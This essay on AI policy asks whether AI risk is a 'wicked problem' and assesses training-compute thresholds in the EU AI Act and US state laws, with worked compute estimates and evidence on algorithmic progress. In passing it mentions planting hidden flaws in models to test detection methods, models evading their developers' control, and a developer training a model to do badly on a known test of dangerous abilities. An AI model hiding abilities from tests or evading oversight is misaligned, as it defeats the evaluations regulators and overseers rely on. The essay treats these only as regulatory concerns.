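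One commenter replied that most societies already have a decent answer to whose wishes count: adults can do what they like unless they harm someone else, and most AI companies apply roughly that rule to their users. The analogies also have a flaw. A bridge needs inspections for as long as it stands, but engineers know how to build one, so alignment's need for maintenance doesn't show that it lacks a technical solution. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) draw a more modest conclusion about policy in general, that governments should aim for progress on such problems and stop promising to solve them.

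People who use the label "wicked" want very different things, which is a bad sign for the label. Doker wants rules that stay open to change because AGI is wicked. Levin and colleagues, whose 2012 paper has "constraining our future selves" in its title, wanted climate policies that would be hard to undo because climate change is super wicked. Gruetzemacher likes that idea and suggests it could help with AI.

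### The case against the word

In the Swedish article *De lömska lömska problemen*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) argue that the concept of a wicked problem has made it harder to see how to solve our greatest challenges. Rittel and Webber contrasted social problems with a kind of science in which researchers define a problem, list the possible solutions and find the right one. Arrhenius and Roussos reply that much of science was never this tidy. Climate scientists, for example, disagree about how to model the warming that would eventually follow from a given rise in carbon dioxide, and their choices have moral and political consequences.

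They also think that Rittel and Webber were too gloomy about social science. Rittel and Webber declared in their 1973 paper that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. Economists have since run field experiments to find out what reduces poverty, and Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

Several of the ten properties also look less special because ordinary problems share them. People stop working on trivial problems, as well as policy problems, when they run out of time or money. Nobody can trace all the consequences of any action, including a policy. Every patient is unique, as every freeway is, yet medicine works because patients are similar enough to learn from. Planners can likewise learn from earlier freeways, and can even fix a bad one.

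As a result, it is unclear what the word covers. Every social problem is wicked on a loose reading, but hardly any are on a strict one. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who thought that few problems, if any, had all the attributes. So someone who calls AI risk wicked may be saying almost nothing, or something probably false. An English summary of the Swedish article, the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, describes the term as "a dramatic label without clear conditions for how it should be used".

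These objections seem mostly correct, but Arrhenius and Roussos concede that social problems are connected, that people's values conflict, and that templates and simple rules won't easily solve complex problems. They also complain that political conflict is missing from the list of ten. A compute threshold is about as simple as a rule can be, so these concessions matter more here than the dispute about freeways. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) looks at climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, where science is central to the debate, and concludes that more information is unlikely to be enough to end the conflict.

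Turnbull and Hoppe (2018) also reject the concept in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, but they offer a replacement, which they explain more fully in a later paper, Hoppe and Turnbull's *The politicality of problem structuring*. They define a problem as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, so people can be unsure of the facts, divided over values, or both. If people know the facts and share the values, the problem is structured. If they do neither, it is unstructured, which is close to what Rittel and Webber meant by wicked. Many problems fall in between. People may agree on a goal without knowing how to reach it, or know how to do something but disagree about whether they should.

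On this account, problems are hard largely because people remain far apart in their ideas and interests. Officials make progress by breaking the question into smaller ones, settling some and reopening others. For instance, governments could agree on how to count a model's training operations while still arguing about what to use the count for. Taming a problem in this way is normal but slow. Hoppe and Turnbull draw on the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that well-structured problems are usually ill-structured ones that professionals have spent a long time breaking down.

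They go further and say that no problem is wicked in itself, and that a problem keeps its structure only as long as a dominant group defines it that way. That is hard to accept for the factual half of their scheme, because whether a model can give a beginner working instructions for a bomb doesn't depend on which group is dominant.

Many alignment researchers could say that this dispute has little to do with their work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) considers whether problems such as aligning AI with human goals are wicked, and concludes that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions of the problems". Sharpened problems are common in technical research. For example, a researcher can plant a hidden flaw in a model and give the model to a colleague to see whether the colleague's method finds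 it. The experiment has a clear result, another laboratory can repeat it, and there is a lot of ordinary technical work like this to do. But the sharpened version doesn't test whether a method that catches planted flaws also catches the ones nobody planted, and someone still has to show that it does.

### Four questions about one model

The dispute is easier to settle one question at a time than for AI risk as a whole. Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to release it. The company faces at least four questions, which fall in different places in Hoppe and Turnbull's scheme.

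| Question | Do people know the facts? | Do they share the values? | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many operations did the training take? | Yes, from the company's records | Yes, once they agree on what to count | Structured |
| Is a formal proof about the company's software valid? | Yes, a program can check it | Yes, for the property it proves | Structured |
| Does the model help a novice build a weapon? | Only in part | Mostly | Agreed goal, uncertain facts |
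| How much risk is acceptable, and to whom? | Only in part | No | Unstructured |

Counting operations is arithmetic, but somebody has to decide which ones to include. Suppose the main training run took 9 × 10^24 operations, and the company used another 2 × 10^24 to generate some of the training text. The model is over the European threshold if both figures count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, but under it if only the main run counts. Whether a model is over the threshold becomes a tame question once there is a rule for which operations to count.

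A formal proof about software shows that a program has an exactly stated property, called its specification, and a proof checker can confirm this very reliably. Suppose a company proves that its file system never opens a file for anyone who isn't on the authorised list. The proof is useful, but it doesn't show whether the right people are on the list, or whether one of them will email the file to a stranger. Software developers often have to write the specification themselves, and nobody knows how to write one for "this model will not help anyone do serious harm".

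Whether the model would help a novice build a weapon is a factual question, and nearly everyone would prefer the answer to be no. It is difficult to answer, but calling it wicked would add nothing. Researchers can study it with the sort of experiment that Arrhenius and Roussos have in mind. They could give 80 novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, and let half of them use the model. Suppose 5 of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with 2 of the 40 without it. Chance alone could produce that difference, even though it looks large. If the model made no difference and the same seven people were going to succeed anyway, at least five of them would end up in the model's group about one time in five. A bigger trial would make chance less of a problem, but it wouldn't show how well the harmless task stands in for building a real weapon, which researchers can't ask people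 to do.

The question about acceptable risk is different because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that releasing the model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, but also speeds up medical research enough to save five lives a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, so someone who only counts lives would release it. Someone else might object that the people at risk never agreed to it, or that a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Neither has miscalculated, and no experiment could show which of them is right.

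The commenter's rule about not harming others doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover risks. Every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians, and most societies accept that risk up to a limit that somebody has to choose. Levine, in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, separates the difficulties of getting knowledge and making moral choices from the question of who has the standing to decide. A company might choose a sensible level of risk and still have no right to choose it for everybody else. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends at least an honest account of how the different parties see the problem and its possible solutions, as a basis for seeking broad agreement.

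Whether the model is safe enough to release depends on both its effect on novices and how much risk people will accept. That makes the release decision unstructured, even if the company has counted its operations exactly or proved things about its file system. The alignment researcher and Gruetzemacher can therefore both be right, since the researcher is the one describing the day's work as ordinary engineering and Gruetzemacher's claim is about the decision the company makes with the results.

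### The warning without the word

Rittel and Webber's warning can be restated without mentioning wicked problems. Adopting a measure is dangerous when people disagree about what it should measure, when it leaves out something important that its users don't know about, and when it will be hard to replace.

The objections from Arrhenius and Roussos don't apply to this version, because it doesn't claim that social problems are a special class or that science can't study them. It is also easier to check, because a legislator can ask the people affected whether they would have chosen the measure, ask its designers what it misses, and estimate how hard it would be to switch to another.

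The restated warning depends mostly on the hidden omission. Disagreement about a measure makes an omission more likely, since critics often object because the measure ignores something they care about. The English waiting-time targets fit this fairly well, because few people disputed the goal and the worst injuries involved follow-up appointments, which the eye clinic's target left out. The restated warning also covers some tame problems that Rittel and Webber's version would miss, such as a valid proof of the wrong property.

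Hoppe and Turnbull reject the word "wicked" but give nearly the same warning. They think politics pulls people towards treating problems as structured. Those in power can make a question seem settled by suppressing it rather than resolving it through argument and evidence. Policies then often harden into doctrines, and the organisations that carry them out remain set up to solve past problems.

Rittel and Webber thought that social problems were never finally solved, and that planners who ignored this were behaving badly as well as making a mistake. The new version, a warning about measures, drops both beliefs because it doesn't depend on them. It also leaves more room for research, because a good trial with novices can show what a test has been missing. But if Gruetzemacher is right that time is running out, regulators may have to choose a measure before anyone has run the trial.

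This makes the difficulty of replacing the measure matter more, but that difficulty isn't always bad. Levin and colleagues wanted to make good climate policies hard to reverse because they expected future governments to be short-sighted. An AI safety rule that a government could drop as soon as it became inconvenient wouldn't be worth much. But the same protection is harmful when it covers a bad measure. A legislature that has to act early could make the duty to control dangerous models hard to repeal, while keeping the number used to define those models easy to change. The European AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission amend the compute threshold.

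## Why do AI laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate?

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of the "catastrophic risk" they are meant to prevent. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Californian law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

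But a company can't use this definition to find out whether the law applies to it. Nobody knows before training whether a model will be able to do these things, and experts may still disagree afterwards. So all three states decide which models to regulate by counting the operations used in training, as the European Union does.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain a similar choice. The Commission had to decide which models count as "general-purpose". It thought it impossible to list every ability such a model must have, and companies needed a test that was simple to check. The Commission chose to include models that are trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video, though it called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

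### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard language model, a good estimate is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × N × D*

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used.

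Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

*6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24*

This is 63% of the European threshold of 10^25 for the most advanced models. The developer could cross it without adding a single parameter, by training on about 24 trillion tokens instead. Now take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

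This model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10^26 that the American states use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has the same number of parameters, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists it among the models whose training compute is estimated at 10^25 or more.

The other way to estimate compute starts from the hardware. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed, so an estimate has to assume a lower one. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model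 that used 6.5 × 10^23 operations over 370,000 chip-hours on newer H100s. Each chip therefore averaged about 490 trillion operations a second, roughly half of its maximum.

The total also depends on what the law counts. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, count the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model (train it further to adapt it), so the company in the last section would be over the European threshold. The American state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but don't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different totals under European and American law.

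Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators would have to keep recounting. But later improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. If the 70-billion-parameter model gained the equivalent of a fivefold increase from 1% more compute, it might perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, while its official total rose only from 6.3 to 6.4 × 10^24. Including fine-tuning would make the count more complete, but the count still wouldn't measure how much the added compute improved the model.

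### What the laws require

A company that crosses a threshold may have to *report* a training run, a test result or an accident to the government or the public. It may also have to *evaluate* what the model can do, or *mitigate* the risk, for instance by adding filters or guarding the model's weights against theft.

| Law | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duties above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
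|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the classification | Report the model within two weeks, and report serious incidents; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate its risks; keep it secure | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
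| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | All developers: publish basic facts about the model, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Large developers: also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
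| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

The executive order only required reporting. Heim and Koessler point out that companies had no duty to run safety tests, but a company with no results to share would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. This removed the only threshold in the table made for biology, which was a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that the biology threshold made sense, since researchers knew little about how such models improve with more computing and many laboratories could afford to cross it. Still, none of the other laws in the table sets a separate, lower threshold for any dangerous subject.

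The European Act goes furthest, because crossing its threshold brings all three kinds of duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will cross the threshold, and within two weeks at the latest. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop.

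In the American states, the duty to mitigate is less direct. A large developer has to write down how it will assess dangerous capabilities and respond to them, and then do what it wrote. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for first breaking its own framework and up to $3 million for later violations. But the state doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. The compute threshold brings the company under the law, but the company chooses most of the standards it has to meet.

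The revenue test strongly affects who has these duties. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. In California it has to publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment. A company with $10 billion in revenue and the same model has to publish both. If the richer company's largest model was trained with only 9 × 10^25 operations, the company would have no duties under the law.

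The revenue test is meant to protect smaller companies. It is hard to justify as a way of sorting models by danger, since identical models are equally dangerous whoever owns them. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but admitted in the same findings that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. New York's lawmakers originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but later replaced that with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopted the figure too.

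### The case for counting operations

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and asked whether the state should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks". In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree that a good test of what a model can do is a better guide to risk than compute. But they argue that compute is the best measure available when a regulator has to decide which models to test.

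The case for using training compute rests on scaling laws. As developers use more compute, a model's *loss*, which measures its errors in predicting data, falls in a fairly regular way. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. Better models can also do more damage, because criminals can use them for harder jobs and more people rely on them.

Each of these links is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8 in strength. If nothing else connects compute and risk, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Using compute is then much better than choosing models at random, but it is not a good way to decide what safeguards a particular model needs. Heim and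 Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The link between loss and capability is perhaps the most awkward for regulators, because abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But according to the article, all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. For example, instructions for a weapon might be useless unless they are entirely correct.

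If abilities can appear without warning, it makes sense to look hardest at the largest models, even before anybody knows what to look for. This is the main argument of Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in reply to Newsom. It is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon acquire. The most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so the essay argues that new dangers would probably appear in those models first. It concedes that compute thresholds do little about other harms, such as racial bias or fake sexual images.

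Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, because they plan the model's parameter count (N) and the amount of training data (D). A company about to spend millions of dollars on chips has reason to get the estimate right. Developers can't test a model until it exists, so an early estimate is useful for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from thieves, who could steal a model before anyone had tested it.

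Compute is also fairly hard to disguise. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, so an outsider could check a developer's figure without seeing its data or the design of its model. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities with little harm to itself, but cutting the training compute usually produces a weaker model.

Compute thresholds largely avoid one form of Goodhart's law, in which people improve a measure without improving what it stands for. English ambulance services, for example, could improve their response times by altering the records, without helping patients. A developer who trains a much smaller model to stay under a compute threshold has probably made a less dangerous one, at least if it uses the same methods, which is mostly what a regulator would want.

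The argument is weaker close to the threshold, though. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut its training data by a tenth, which would bring the run down to 9.9 × 10^24, below the European threshold, and still get a model that was almost as good. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also warns that companies may find creative ways to account for their computing, or move it to countries with looser rules, and that the industry has no standard way to measure it. The Transformer essay argues, however, that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is probably true of outright fraud, but a company could also underreport because its lawyers sincerely believe that some of the computing doesn't count.

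Finally, models that take more compute to train cost more to train. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 about $70 million, not including staff or earlier experiments. A university department or small start-up could rarely afford either, so a high threshold spares them without a written exemption. This protection weakens over time, because the computing a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. The revenue test in the state laws keeps the heavier duties off small companies even as computing gets cheaper.

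The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, but this is hard to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that evaluators have no agreed method, that good tests are slow and expensive, that small changes in a question's wording can change the results, and that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Counting a model's users would be easier, but a regulator can do that only after release. California's lawmakers seem to have found this kind of reasoning persuasive. Under SB 53, state officials who review the definitions each year must consider whether a developer can work out in advance if it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The officials must also keep the definition focused on frontier models, but the criteria favour a measure that is easy to use.

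### Compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve *only* as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine which safeguards each model needs. The Institute for Law & AI article and the Transformer essay recommend much the same. The main defenders of compute thresholds don't think that a large training run makes a model dangerous, or that a small one makes it safe.

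Heim and Koessler reach this conclusion by matching measures to duties. A measure that is easy to take but only loosely related to risk should trigger light duties that a developer can later drop, such as notifying the regulator and running tests. Burdensome or permanent duties should depend on a better measure, even if it is harder to take. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, such as tighter security, provided that the developer can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

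Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer study, without treating the threshold as the point where harm begins. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level before it carries out a full study of the ecological risk. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society.

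A compute threshold saves money on evaluations but can miss dangerous models. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that developers release 500 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and is always correct. Five of the models are dangerous, and four of those are above the threshold. Evaluating all 500 costs $500 million and finds all five. Evaluating only the 20 above the threshold costs $20 million and finds four, so finding the fifth would cost another $480 million. The Transformer essay raises this concern about cost for start-ups, which would have to pay for many of the extra evaluations and might not survive.

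Whether $480 million is too much depends on what the fifth model could do. If it could help somebody start a pandemic, the money would be very well spent. The example also assumes that we know how many dangerous models are below the threshold, which a regulator who only evaluates the models above it will never learn.

The European Act is fairly close to what the defenders recommend. Heim and Koessler thought that its duty to mitigate risks might go too far for a rule based on compute, but that regulators could interpret the duty as depending on evaluation results. The Commission can also exempt or add individual models. Many of the Act's other rules apply however little compute a model used. These include bans on practices such as social scoring and rules for high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, both listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

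The state laws also use compute as a trigger for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since the safeguards are supposed to depend on each developer's own assessments. For models below that threshold, compute is much closer to a final decision on whether they need safeguards. California encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it, and state officials can't extend the law to an individual model that looks dangerous. Ordinary criminal and liability law still applies to these models, but mostly after the harm has happened.

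### Which models are above the thresholds?

A compute threshold is only useful as a filter if it catches a manageable number of models and they are the right ones. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above 10^25 operations, Inflection-2. Outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too, and there may have been a handful of others. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Researchers estimated that one biology model had crossed the executive order's lower threshold for such models, 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models of any kind above 10^23, compared with two in 2017.

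These counts are now far too low. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest runs in December 2026 use nearly 30 times as much compute as those in July 2024. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations in July 2024, about as much as GPT-4 took, would now be using more than 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold in the state laws.

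The thresholds in the laws were choices about which models to regulate, and a fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator can set the threshold above the most advanced existing models, level with them, or below them. The 2023 executive order took the most lenient option, with a threshold of 10^26 that no known model had reached. The states kept the same number in 2025 and 2026. If training compute had kept growing at the same rate, some existing models would have reached it by then.

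The Commission raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models before anyone had to comply with it. It first proposed 10^22 operations, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and the final guidelines set 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the Act should cover. It changed the number because it had reconsidered whom to regulate, not because any measurement of danger had changed.

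The European Act uses both a compute threshold and a written description to identify the most advanced models, and the two match less well as training runs grow. The description is meant to cover models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones. In 2024, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations was near the front, so the threshold and the description roughly agreed. If growth has continued, the largest training runs now use nearly fifty times as much compute. The Act still presumes that a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, and its developer has to persuade the Commission otherwise.

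## When does training compute stop tracking danger?

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some that are no longer among the most capable. Critics worry more about dangerous models that stay below the threshold. This can happen because developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, or because the abilities come from something the laws don't count.

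Hooker (2024) was early to make this criticism. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker looked at two years of scores on a public leaderboard for language models and found that more and more of the models with over 13 billion parameters scored worse than the best smaller one. Falcon 180B, for example, scored well below Llama-3 8B despite having more than 20 times as many parameters.

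This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hooker compared models by their number of parameters, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. By the formula in the last section, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if its developer uses 22.5 times as much text. Training datasets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a new small model may have used more compute than its size suggests.

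Hooker also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but both effects already occur in models far below the thresholds. Hooker also complained that the American threshold covered no deployed model, but the largest training runs have probably passed it since.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, updated the criticism in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind. The article lists three problems: some kinds of training improve a model far more than others for the same compute, the usual count leaves out some of the computing that goes into a model, and a model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to when they use it. Epoch AI thought that compute was a reasonable proxy when lawmakers drafted the European Act, but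 that it had been getting worse since.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C operations to a threshold T is:

*years = log(C / T) / log(r)*

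*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 for r, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Suppose a model needs 10^26 training operations today before it can help a novice make a pathogen. If r is 3, developers will be able to produce that ability below the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 2.1 years. If r is 60, it will take about 7 months. Getting below 10^23, where the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model starts, would take about 6.3 years or 20 months, respectively.

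Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He concludes that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous models has to fall as methods improve. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Defenders of thresholds accept that the numbers will go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, named efficiency gains and distillation among the likely causes and recommended updating the thresholds. But it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower them. As Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, one group of researchers recommended raising the European threshold tenfold,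 to 10^26, while Barnett's argument implies lowering it.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise at the same rate. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should fall at least threefold a year. Starting from 10^26, the first would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years and the second would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 or lower, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

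Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, ranked by their properties. Ranking them by compute would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would rise with the frontier even if smaller models were becoming dangerous. Hooker also recommended combining several measures into a risk index, which would help more. Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes the same dilemma: if governments keep raising the threshold, smaller companies will soon reach the same abilities while staying below it, but a fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry.

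A threshold can still give regulators time. The first developer to reach a new ability will probably need a very large training run, so regulators can hear about the ability before smaller developers catch up. How much warning they get depends heavily on r.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It can be faster because followers know the ability is achievable and can train on the first model's output. Catch-up progress is more relevant for a regulator worried about models below a threshold.

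| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| The main training run only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Catching up with earlier leading models, median | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

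The lowest figure comes from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the tenfold figure, but its individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". Scher produced the last two figures from the same data.

Scher grouped models by their scores on a set of ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The slopes implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by between twofold and about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. His average, which gave more weight to the levels he trusted more, was near 60-fold.

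The 30,000-fold result rests on six models released within seven months. Grok 3 was the first, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. xAI had simply used a lot of compute to train Grok 3. As Scher admits, nobody had invented a much better way to train models in that week. A commenter on the post thought that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model explained the whole result, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed both and the average fell only to 44-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, but he thinks anything from 2-fold to 200-fold is plausible.

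Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives a more extreme example of the problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and had used about a fifth of the compute. If the same thing happened every month for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho mentions other sources of error. Companies often don't publish their training compute, some developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and researchers usually ignore the compute that went into a larger model whose output helped to train a smaller one. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

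The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 operations, the trend implies a gain of over 20,000-fold, but this is a large extrapolation because none of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations.

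A later version of the paper concludes that algorithmic progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed. If the pattern holds, people with little computing power would benefit less from new methods than the large companies that regulators already watch, which would strengthen the case for compute thresholds. But Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and small developers may find good data easier to get than thousands of chips.

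### Reasoning training

Language model training used to consist mostly of predicting the next piece of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers now add reasoning training, in which the model works through problems and is rewarded for good answers. The American state laws include this compute in the total, but they count an operation used for reasoning training the same as any other.

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

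OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model it built o1 from or how much compute it used, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training doesn't explain all of its improvement. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% at the start of reasoning training to 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Neither comparison measured danger directly, though a model that is much better at solving scientific problems could plausibly be more useful to someone designing a weapon.

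Pre-training still matters because reasoning training works well only on a model that is already strong. The compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. As companies use more compute for reasoning training, it will make up a larger share of the total, but two models with the same total could still differ greatly in what they can do.

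### Computing at the time of use

People can also get more out of a trained model by using more compute when it runs, which is called inference. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model writes a working computer exploit on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

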